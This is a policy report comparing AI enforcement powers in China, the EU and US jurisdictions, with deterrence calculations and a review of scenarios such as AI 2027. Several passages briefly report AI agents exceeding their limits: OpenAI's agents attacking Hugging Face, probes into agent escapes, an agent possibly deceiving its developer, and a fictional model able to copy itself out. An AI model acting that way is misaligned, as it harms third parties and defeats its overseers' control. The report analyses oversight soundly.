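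During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how its algorithms work. The Measures set no deadline for the answers and do not require officials to suspect a violation first. The provider must also give "necessary" technical support, which could include access to the model, though the text mentions neither weights nor source code.

A summons is harsher in practice than the written rules suggest. Officials meet the company's head and explain what they want changed, and Article 58 then requires the company to change it. Officials can also announce the summons, which immediately alerts the company's customers and investors.

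A company can ask a higher authority to reconsider a penalty, or sue the regulator in an administrative court. Large technology companies rarely do either in public, since they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product.

### The fines

The 2022 rules cap fines at 100,000 yuan, about $14,700 at the exchange rate in CSET's translation. Officials can fine a provider for launching a service without an algorithm filing, but only if the provider refuses to correct this or the case is serious. In those cases, they must also suspend updates to the service. The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own and refer to other laws.

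The amended Cybersecurity Law has two scales of fines that matter most for AI services. Article 61 covers companies that neglect their network security.

| Result of the neglect | Fine for the company | Fine for the managers responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | 10,000–50,000 yuan | None |
| Harm to cybersecurity, or refusal to fix the problem | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million yuan | 50,000–200,000 yuan |
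| Exceptionally severe consequences | 2 million–10 million yuan | 200,000–1 million yuan |

Article 69 covers companies that fail to stop the spread of banned information. Fines range from 50,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). In the top penalty tier, officials must also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke a licence.

The amendment raised these amounts considerably and, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), also widened the law's reach abroad. Before 2026, the maximum fine for an ordinary company that neglected its network security was 100,000 yuan. Officials had to order a correction first and could fine the company only if it refused or harm resulted. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, they can now issue a correction order, a warning and a fine together. The amendment also added an article on AI, which commits the state to support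 research and strengthen supervision but creates no new duties for developers.

Article 69 refers to information published by a service's users and to orders that a company ignores, so it does not clearly cover a banned answer written by the company's own chatbot. The Interim Measures help the regulator by treating the provider as the producer of the content. Officials can also order the company to stop the answers and punish it if it doesn't.

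The largest possible fine comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which the Interim Measures also refer to. It allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. A developer with 100 billion yuan in revenue could therefore be fined 5 billion yuan for misusing its users' data. The maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, for exceptionally severe security failures.

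### What the rules leave out

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures. Providing access through an API counts as providing a service, so a company can't avoid the rules just by selling to other software companies.

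Publishing a model's weights on a foreign website does not clearly count as serving the public in mainland China. The EU may regulate such a model if its developer offers it in the EU. The EU's AI Office sent some of its first binding requests to Chinese companies.

China's Ministry of Commerce separately regulates technology exports. Technology on a restricted list needs an export licence, while for other technology the contract generally only has to be registered. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would also apply to deploying abroad a model that contains restricted technology, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

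A week later, state television disclosed on a social media account it runs that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. MiniMax confirmed that the registration covered some recent and forthcoming models. So the export procedure covers some releases that the CAC's filing may miss. But its purpose is to keep important technology in China, so a dangerous but commonplace model might pass easily.

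### Do the tests cover severe risks?

The tests would detect a chatbot that insults national heroes much more reliably than one that could help attack a power grid. Law scholar Zou and journalism scholar Zhang say the Interim Measures focus particularly on the security of information content. CSET similarly said that the 2024 draft of the national standard contained some cybersecurity requirements but was mainly about preventing objectionable content.

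The 2024 technical document told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But none of the 31 risks in its test list specifically covers these dangers. A provider could ask its model the required 2,000 questions without finding out whether the model can plan a cyberattack on its own.

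The requirement is weakened further because the standard is recommended, not mandatory. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, stands for "recommended", while mandatory Chinese standards have the prefix GB alone. The Chinese original also labels the appendices on risks and assessment methods as informative, meaning they give guidance, whereas the 2024 document included the assessment requirements in the main text.

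This matters less for content, because a provider that ignores the recommended tests will probably fail the official review. The review could put the same pressure on providers to test for severe risks if officials asked about them. Officials might already ask privately about some models, but no published rule requires them to.

Chinese authorities and companies discuss severe risks in non-binding documents. In December 2024, 17 companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba signed voluntary safety commitments. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. None of the binding rules on AI services requires a developer to test a model for these dangers before training it, using it internally or releasing it.

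General cybersecurity law would cover some of the consequences. The Cybersecurity Law bans breaking into other people's networks, and rules in force since November 2025 generally require ordinary companies to report a significant cybersecurity incident within four hours. If a Chinese developer's agents attacked a platform as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials could investigate under these rules, but only after the attack, and they would face the same doubts about intent as in Europe.

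### What regulators have done

Most of the published penalties have been imposed on small providers over content. In 2024, regulators in a district of Chongqing made an AI writing website suspend its text-generation function for 15 days after it produced banned material. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison over obscene conversations the app produced. One received four years and the other 18 months. *人工智能月刊* (January 2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the appeal was heard that month and describes the case as the first of its kind in China.

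The CAC also runs campaigns against many services at once. In the first phase of a campaign in 2025, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. In July 2026, it announced that the first phase of a new campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). The product totals include minor apps and do not separate products the CAC shut down from those it only corrected.

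Large companies have mostly faced summonses and orders. In September 2025, the CAC had local offices summon ByteDance's news app Toutiao and Alibaba's browser and news platform UC over harmful items in their lists of popular topics. Both received warnings and orders to correct the problem, and had to discipline the staff responsible. These cases concerned recommendations and trending lists rather than generative models, but they show that the CAC is willing to publicly reprimand large companies.

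The clearest recent effect on the large companies' AI products came from a new rule on services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as AI companions. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 that would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

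The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies were withdrawing their humanlike custom agents. Neither company had first lost a case or paid a fine. Users often design the personalities of custom agents themselves, so the companies would have found it hard to check each one. The CAC's figures for September and October include one newly filed human-like service, so the rules have not closed the market altogether.

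Moonshot and Alibaba went through the CAC's review in 2024, and DeepSeek went through the export registration in 2026. As of 4 December 2026, there were no widely reported cases of Chinese regulators fining DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba over the safety of a model, or ordering any of them to withdraw a model.

### Can the regulators stop any lab they want?

One view is that Chinese regulators can stop any AI lab at will. The best evidence is their treatment of companies outside AI, which suggests they could act the same way against DeepSeek. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market launch of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. In July 2021, the CAC had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores, days after the ride-hailing company sold shares in New York. A year later it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, more than $1 billion, under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and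 personal information.

The AI rules make it easier for officials to intervene. A lab needs approval for its next service, and officials can suspend its current one because of a risk without first persuading a judge. ByteDance and Alibaba gave up a product feature before the new rules applied, which suggests they did not expect to gain much by resisting.

The other view is that industrial policy restrains the regulators. China wants its AI companies to compete with American ones, and the history of the Interim Measures supports this view. The draft of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version calls for measures to improve accuracy, drops the retraining deadline and the fines, and exempts research. It was also signed by the ministries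 responsible for economic planning, science and industry, which have reasons to help the companies grow.

Local regulators have a similar conflict because they do the first review while their governments compete to attract AI companies. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, as an industrial achievement. An official who delays a promising local model has to explain the delay to colleagues who want more filed models.

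The draft export controls show a similar balance. The Ministry of Commerce stressed that companies could still export most AI technology, and promised simpler procedures for open-source models. Lawyers quoted in udn's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* said the draft reflected several of the companies' concerns, but their comments came through a state media account, which had an interest in making the controls look reasonable.

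The lack of public action against the leading labs fits the second view, but it is weak evidence. Officials review services before release and can deal with most objections in private, so the public record would look much the same whether they were strict or lenient.

Both views are partly right, because the regulators' behaviour depends on the subject. They are strict about political content and quick to act on social harms such as dependence on AI companions, even when large companies lose users as a result. They have shown much less interest in making those companies prove that their models are safe from severe misuse or loss of control. The state could almost certainly stop a lab if senior leaders wanted it to, but they would first have to know that something was wrong. If the danger came from a model that the lab used only internally, they would not routinely learn of it through the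 filing process.

In July 2026, China's planning agency announced that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree. If that law covered development and internal use, the CAC or another body could extend advance review to the models that the current rules leave out.

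## How the powers compare in reach, money, staff and speed

The table answers the seven questions for each regime as of 4 December 2026.

| Regime | Who is covered | Stage | Information | Inspection of the model | Stopping a model | Money | Who decides | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | From release; testing and internal use in dispute | Anything needed to assess compliance | Yes, including weights | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission, then EU courts | Requests for information; no proceedings or fines |
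| California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; penalties only for large ones | Training, internal use and release | Regular reports; more by subpoena | No | Not under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | A court, after the Attorney General sues | No public case under SB 53; a lawsuit against OpenAI under older laws |
| New York | As in California, if the model has a link to the state | Internal use and release | Regular reports; DIGIT can add duties by regulation | No | Not under the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | A court; DIGIT for the daily fine | In force from 1 January 2027; registration open |
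| Illinois | As in California | Internal use and release | Regular reports; redacted audits from 2028 | No; a private auditor may get access from 2028 | Not under SB 315 | Same amounts as New York | A court, after the Attorney General sues | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| US federal (FTC) | Almost any business | Any | Civil investigative demands and special reports | No specific power | Only through an order or settlement | Usually nothing for a first breach; $53,088 per violation of an order | FTC and federal courts | Investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic |
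| China | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Before launch and afterwards | Explanations of data and algorithms | Tests of the service; wider access unclear | Yes | Up to 10 million yuan, or 5% of turnover under the privacy law | CAC and local offices, then courts | 1,245 services filed; no widely reported fine over a leading lab's model |

### What officials can see and what they can stop

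In every regime, officials depend heavily on what the company tells them. Developers in Europe and the American states write their own safety documents and report their own incidents. A Chinese provider writes most of the questions on the test its model has to pass, although officials add some. Even the Commission, which has the widest powers, had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic in October how many incidents there had been.

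The most useful powers also belong to different governments. California receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use only internally, and New York will from January, but neither state's frontier law lets officials test such a model or stop its use. The Commission and the CAC can test a model and take it off the market, but the Chinese rules exempt internal use, and the AI Act may exempt it too. The Commission and the CAC may therefore never learn of a dangerous model that is used only internally.

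Governments could narrow this gap by sharing reports, but SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the bodies that can receive California's. If the Commission needed the summaries a developer sent to California to assess a model on sale in Europe, it could ask the developer for them. The developer might reply that summaries about an unreleased model are irrelevant, which would bring back the dispute over the research exemption.

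The Commission and the CAC can restrict a model before a judge reviews the case, but a state attorney general has to persuade a judge first. Delay therefore mostly helps the company in California, while in Europe a provider whose model is off the market has more reason than the regulator to want the case resolved quickly.

The difference is smaller than it looks for fines, because a court can suspend a fine while the company challenges it. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended a €15 million Italian fine against OpenAI for the duration of OpenAI's challenge, after the company provided a guarantee for the full amount.

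### What the penalties are worth

OpenAI's annualised revenue, the latest pace of sales projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, had given a much higher figure from unnamed sources. The lower figure is more plausible because *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself gave investors the $50 billion figure that month, and its revenue from July to September was $10 billion.

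Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that pace, it would earn roughly $68 billion a year, so the right-hand column of the next table roughly shows its position. The two companies' figures are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

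| Penalty | At $50 billion a year | At $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| A full year of New York's daily fine for not registering ($365,000) | 4 minutes of revenue | 3 minutes |
| Maximum for a first violation in the three states ($1 million) | 10.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois ($3 million) | 31.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Penalties upheld against Johnson & Johnson under California's older laws ($302 million) | 2.2 days | 1.6 days |
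| EU maximum of 3%, if turnover equals this revenue | 11 days | 11 days |

The last row overstates what the EU could fine a fast-growing company, because the 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times that of a year earlier, so it took in about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If every quarter of 2025 had been the same, its turnover for the year would have been about $14 billion, which would limit a fine in December 2026 to about $420 million, or three days of revenue at the current pace.

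A fine in 2027 would probably be calculated on turnover in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the second and third quarters alone, which would allow a fine of about $500 million. Anthropic's growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion over the first three quarters, enough for a fine of about $1 billion. If the companies keep growing, the maximum fine will be higher the longer a case takes.

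Revenue is also only one measure of what a company can bear. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. Investors who accept such losses for growth are unlikely to worry about a state penalty, but they might worry about an order that stops the growth.

Other EU laws allow larger percentages. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives maximums of 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He also gives a maximum of 1% for a model provider that withholds information or refuses access. That seems to be a mistake, since Article 101 of the AI Act sets 3% for those breaches too, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives the same figure. The difference matters because a lower maximum could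 make it cheaper for a provider to refuse access than to reveal a serious breach.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition for deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

probability of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has revenue of $4 billion. It has promised in its safety framework to have outside tests done, which would delay a new model by three weeks. The model would earn an extra $10 million a week, so Larkfield would gain $30 million by skipping the tests.

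California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Larkfield would gain $30 million, so even if it were certain to be caught, it would be $29 million better off after paying the maximum for a single violation. A court would have to count more than 30 violations for the penalty to exceed the gain.

In the EU, skipping the tests could breach the duty to assess systemic risks. The maximum fine would be 3% of $4 billion, or $120 million. Larkfield would be deterred if the probability of that fine were above 25%, because 25% of $120 million is $30 million.

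Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Commission finds out, a 50% chance that it then pursues the case to a fine, and an 80% chance that the fine survives an appeal. Larkfield multiplies these to get a 20% chance of paying the fine. The expected cost is then $24 million, so the breach is profitable.

Even this assumes the maximum fine. In the earlier invented case, the Commission fined Larkfield a quarter of the maximum. Here that would be $30 million, which would only just cancel the gain even if the fine were certain. Delay weakens the deterrent further, since the company can use the money in the meantime. If Larkfield can earn 10% a year, a $120 million fine due in two years is worth about $99 million today, and the probability of a fine needed to deter the company rises to about 30%.

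The calculation leaves out several things that could matter more than the fine:

- **Loss of market access.** If three months without the EU market would cost Larkfield $200 million, a 5% chance of this adds $10 million to the expected cost. The total becomes $34 million, and the breach no longer pays.
- **Later lawsuits.** Evidence from a regulator's case can help customers, victims and other authorities sue.
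- **Reputation.** Business customers may avoid a developer that lied about its tests, although they may also fail to notice or care.
- **Concealment.** A heavier penalty gives a company more reason to hide a breach, which can lower the probability of being caught.

The formula also treats a company as if one person made the calculation. A safety manager may insist on the tests because the law requires them, even if the finance department disagrees, and the law can help the manager win that argument even if its penalties are trivial.

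The largest developers, though, can gain far more than $30 million by releasing a model early, so the American penalties for a single violation are not enough on their own to deter them. The European fines might deter them, but only if they think there is a real chance of a large one.

### The people who would do the work

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply reported by Pisonero Hernández. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Counts of the unit's staff from late July 2026 are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, while tportal, relaying a Politico report, gives 37 officials.

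Some of the staff know the industry well. Early recruits came from Google, the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

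At the end of July, the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Commission had asked for 38 new posts to supervise AI systems such as chatbots in the financial statement attached to its Omnibus proposal, which the Council of the EU published. If these are the same 38, the unit that supervises the models gains nobody. According to the statement, the Office could move only 15 existing posts to the new work because its staff were already fully occupied.

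Transformer also put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, compared with £100 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot give companies orders. Both figures are older, but the European sum is less than half a day of OpenAI's revenue. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now.

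New York's DIGIT is much smaller, since Hochul named its first full-time employee for the RAISE Act only in September 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower task under SB 53, and the number of its staff working on frontier AI has not been widely reported.

The size of the CAC's AI staff isn't widely reported either, but its output gives some idea of its capacity. It accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than 11 a week. Provincial offices do the first review and providers do much of the testing, so each service may take little of the national office's time. The CAC would find it hard to keep up that pace if each review also tested whether a model could plan a cyberattack.

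Staff numbers alone are a poor measure of skill. California's lawyers can compare a safety framework with a press release, but they need engineers to work out from the logs whether an AI agent deceived its developer. The AI Office has such engineers and can hire outside experts. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

With about 40 people, the AI Office could probably manage a few thorough investigations at a time, so its choice of cases matters. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the small number of companies building the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. This seems right, since checking whether dozens of smaller providers have published their training summaries takes staff away from the models that could do the most damage.

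### How long cases take

Italy took both the fastest and one of the slowest actions against a leading AI company. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT suffered a data breach. Ten days later, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take several steps, including running a public information campaign, according to the Tribunale di Roma.

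The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the ban. It had asked the company for information in April and October 2023 and opened penalty proceedings in January 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the breach and lacked a system for checking users' ages.

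On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company whose only European base is in one member state normally answers to that state's data protection authority for its activities across the EU. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its proceedings.

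The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The judge disagreed, ruling that it should have sent the case to Ireland because it had not yet taken a final decision when the Irish base was recognised. She added that if jurisdiction depended on whether each violation had ended, a court would have to examine the substance of the case just to determine which regulator could bring it.

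The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), calls this a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. The judgment came almost three years after the ban and left OpenAI with nothing to pay.

A case about a general-purpose model could not fail for the same reason, since only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on models. But it could fail in a similar way, because judges may have to decide whether the Act covers OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests of its agents before they can decide whether the company tested carelessly.

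The Commission has also been slow to enforce the Digital Services Act. The duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against the social media platform X on 18 December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. The case took just under two years, and the fine covered only the parts of the original investigation concerning X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

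An AI case might go faster because the Commission has learned from these proceedings, or slower because the law is new and the evidence is more technical. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act was larger and had experience from competition cases. Bloomberg expects the Commission to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). If it does, and they take as long as the case against X, any fines would come around the end of 2028, and appeals could add years.

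Models change much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks later, GPT-5.2 four weeks after that, and GPT-5.3-Codex after another eight weeks. At this pace, it would release about a dozen models during a case as long as the one against X. Not every release is a major advance, but by the time a regulator imposed a fine, few customers would almost certainly still be using the model concerned.

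This makes urgent orders more important than fines when a model is dangerous now. Ten days, as in Italy, is short compared with the gap between releases. The Commission's interim measures could be similarly fast, if the courts accept that the implementing regulation can create them.

### Do the powers change anything if nobody is fined?

The best evidence for pessimism about enforcement comes from European privacy law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in spring 2023. The European authorities also set up a joint taskforce. Three years later, none of these investigations had produced a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, and the only fine was Italy's, which the court annulled. After that fine, an official from another country said their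 own decision on OpenAI was ready for publication, but it never appeared.

Some of those cases may have stalled because OpenAI's Irish base gave the lead to another authority, which is why Italy's case failed. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The ruling matters for the Commission, which can fine a model provider only if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

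The record under the AI laws in Europe and California is too short to prove either side right. SB 53 is eleven months old, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. Still, a company that looked only at this record would not expect a fine.

Optimists can answer that fines are the wrong measure. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training on their data, and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and some technical safeguards. In August 2024, the Irish authority asked a court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed the following month to stop permanently.

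ByteDance and Alibaba likewise withdrew their humanlike custom agents before the new Chinese rules took effect. None of these changes required a fine.

Christoph sees the same effect in the early Digital Services Act cases, where platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission requested information and published preliminary findings. The Commission has also given AI companies a reason to cooperate before any case begins. In its guidelines, it promises more trust to providers that sign the Code of Practice, while those that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

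These examples are good evidence that regulators can change companies' conduct without fining them, but weaker evidence that the threat of a fine changed it. OpenAI faced a ban in Italy, X faced a court order, and the Chinese companies risked losing approval for a product, so each company stood to lose a service or a source of data within weeks. The American state laws contain no comparable threat, so their supporters should be careful about citing the European examples.

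The changes were also easy to check. Anyone could see whether ChatGPT had a privacy notice or whether ByteDance still offered custom agents. But outsiders can't see whether a developer has kept a promise to seal a test environment, and most of the regulators have no right to inspect it.

Soares reported that organisations wrote to the Commission before its powers began, arguing that the credibility of the whole regime depends on using penalties in appropriate cases. This argument probably goes too far for visible breaches, where a quick and believable order can be enough. It is more convincing for breaches inside a lab. If a company expects officials to discover these only rarely, deterring it requires a serious penalty when they do.

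## How scenarios describe enforcement, and whether the law matches

A scenario is a structured story about a possible future, which planners use to test decisions before making them. In several sets of AI scenarios published since 2025, governments restrain AI developers or take them over. These scenarios rarely specify which law or order the government would use, and the British government's sets have no variable for enforcement.

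### Scenarios that leave enforcement out

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first five scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For example, a scenario where AI disrupts the workforce scores 5 on safety and 1 on cooperation.

None of the five scores measures what a regulator can do. The closest is global cooperation, which is high when countries align their regulations and low when their regulations diverge. But two countries with equally weak laws would score higher on it than two with strict but different laws.

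GO-Science deliberately left British policy out of its scenarios so that civil servants could test their own ideas against them. The updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), also omits British policy but does describe what other governments do. In two of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and the US government uses "a range of policy levers" to influence the leading companies but has not taken full ownership of them.

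The phrase "policy lever" could cover almost anything Washington did in 2026. It includes both the White House accord, which had no legal force, and the Federal Trade Commission's demands for documents, which a court can enforce. A planner would prepare differently for each.

GO-Science also assumes, in its notes on the evidence, that regulation has not prevented the events in any of the scenarios. Regulators might have lacked the powers, had them and not used them, or used them and lost in court. These failures have different remedies (respectively, a new statute, more staff or a clearer law), so a policymaker would need to know which one had happened.

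The missing detail matters most in Augmented Growth, the most optimistic scenario. Its security score is 5, and allied countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. Compliance with wider international standards, however, is partial and hard to confirm. An outsider usually has to examine the model or its test records to check whether a developer meets a standard. As of December 2026, the EU has a clear power to demand access to a model, China may have one, and the American states have none. The scenario's good outcome may therefore depend on a power that most of these governments lack.

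In the Open Frontier scenario, Western regulation carries "little weight" over the leading Chinese systems. This only partly matches the law. The EU's AI Office has already sent binding requests to Chinese companies, so its rules reach them. But an order to withdraw a model would achieve little in that scenario, because anyone can download the models.

Other scenario sets vary how the technology develops instead. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* presents four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress, according to a summary in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The pace of progress affects how much time a regulator has to act but does not determine its legal powers.

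### *AI 2027* and the power of the White House

Government control is a large part of the plot of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it uses its AI models to speed up AI research. By February 2027, OpenBrain takes care to keep the White House on its side, since the administration is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". In a note, the writers dismiss Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

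The White House controls OpenBrain without a new statute, starting with a Defense Department contract in late 2026. A staff member then writes a memo with options up to full nationalisation, but the President only adds security requirements to the contract. After Chinese spies steal a model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. By August 2027, the government has ordered the company to restrict its internet connections, and the two have agreed on an emergency shutdown system. The government also has a plan to use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind Biden's reporting duty, to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centres.

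AI 2027 begins to overlap with real law in January 2027, when the fictional company OpenBrain decides to keep a model called Agent-2 for internal use. The model could probably copy itself to other servers if it escaped. About 50 federal officials know its full capabilities, but no state officials do.

Under current law, OpenBrain would also have to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from Agent-2. SB 53 would apply because the company has an office in San Francisco and trained an earlier model with 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold. The summaries would inform the state about the model, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a shutdown. *AI 2027* could not have accounted for the law, which Newsom signed almost six months after the scenario appeared.

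However, the theft of Agent-2, the most important security failure in the story, might not trigger the incident-reporting duty in California or New York. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, and New York copied the definition.

The scenarios' view of the courts looks reasonable. California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes no more than four months to go from Agent-2 to a model that programs better than any human. A judge can act much faster on an emergency request, but the state would first need evidence of the danger.

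Once a model is on sale in the EU, the European Commission can also act against it, so the claim that only the White House can stop the company is too strong. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, a week after giving it to outside evaluators. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can give amateurs detailed instructions. If OpenBrain sold the model in the EU, the Commission could demand the weights and have experts repeat the test. It could also restrict the model without asking a judge first. OpenBrain could avoid this by not selling there, but it would lose customers.

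Before that release, the EU is uninformed because OpenBrain has not offered its best models there. This resembles the real dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The British government is also uninformed, although OpenBrain promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. The company defined deployment as external release, so the promise does not cover models it uses internally.

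Events in 2026 gave some support to the idea that Washington would rely on contracts and emergency powers. During a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, and reportedly suggested that it would let him force the company to hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Such a threat can influence a company even if a court would later reject the legal argument.

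### Central projects and worldwide halts

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, the US government combines the leading AI projects, centralises their computing power and brings in outside researchers. The government is then shaping the developer itself, and a fine or a reporting duty would add little.

The Defense Production Act might allow something similar without formal nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Act lets the President control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If a government project took up the necessary computing power, private companies could no longer train frontier models, even though no law prohibited it. The paper adds that the feasibility of such measures is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Kokotajlo and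 colleagues expect a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' CEOs resisted.

*Soft Nationalization* argues that comparisons with the Manhattan Project are unrealistic because the AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that the US government will instead tighten its control step by step. The government's actions in 2026 were closer to this than to a takeover, although several, such as the accord, were not binding.

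A 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, describes eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The scenarios vary mainly in how centralised AGI development is and which countries gain power from it. Geopolitic.ro (2025), which reprints RAND's description, names three. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

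Centralisation is different from government control, though the two are easily confused. A single company could dominate AI without answering to any regulator, while 50 companies could each need a licence. A planner therefore cannot tell from the number of projects whether officials could stop a dangerous one.

"The Corked Bottle" requires the most legal power, since governments would have to stop development as well as sales. The AI-specific rules now in force in the EU, the American states and China do not clearly give any regulator that power. The EU can restrict a model's availability, and China's filing procedure does not cover AI that is developed but not offered to the public. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development, but Congress has not passed it. A worldwide halt would also need an agreement between governments and a way to check compliance.

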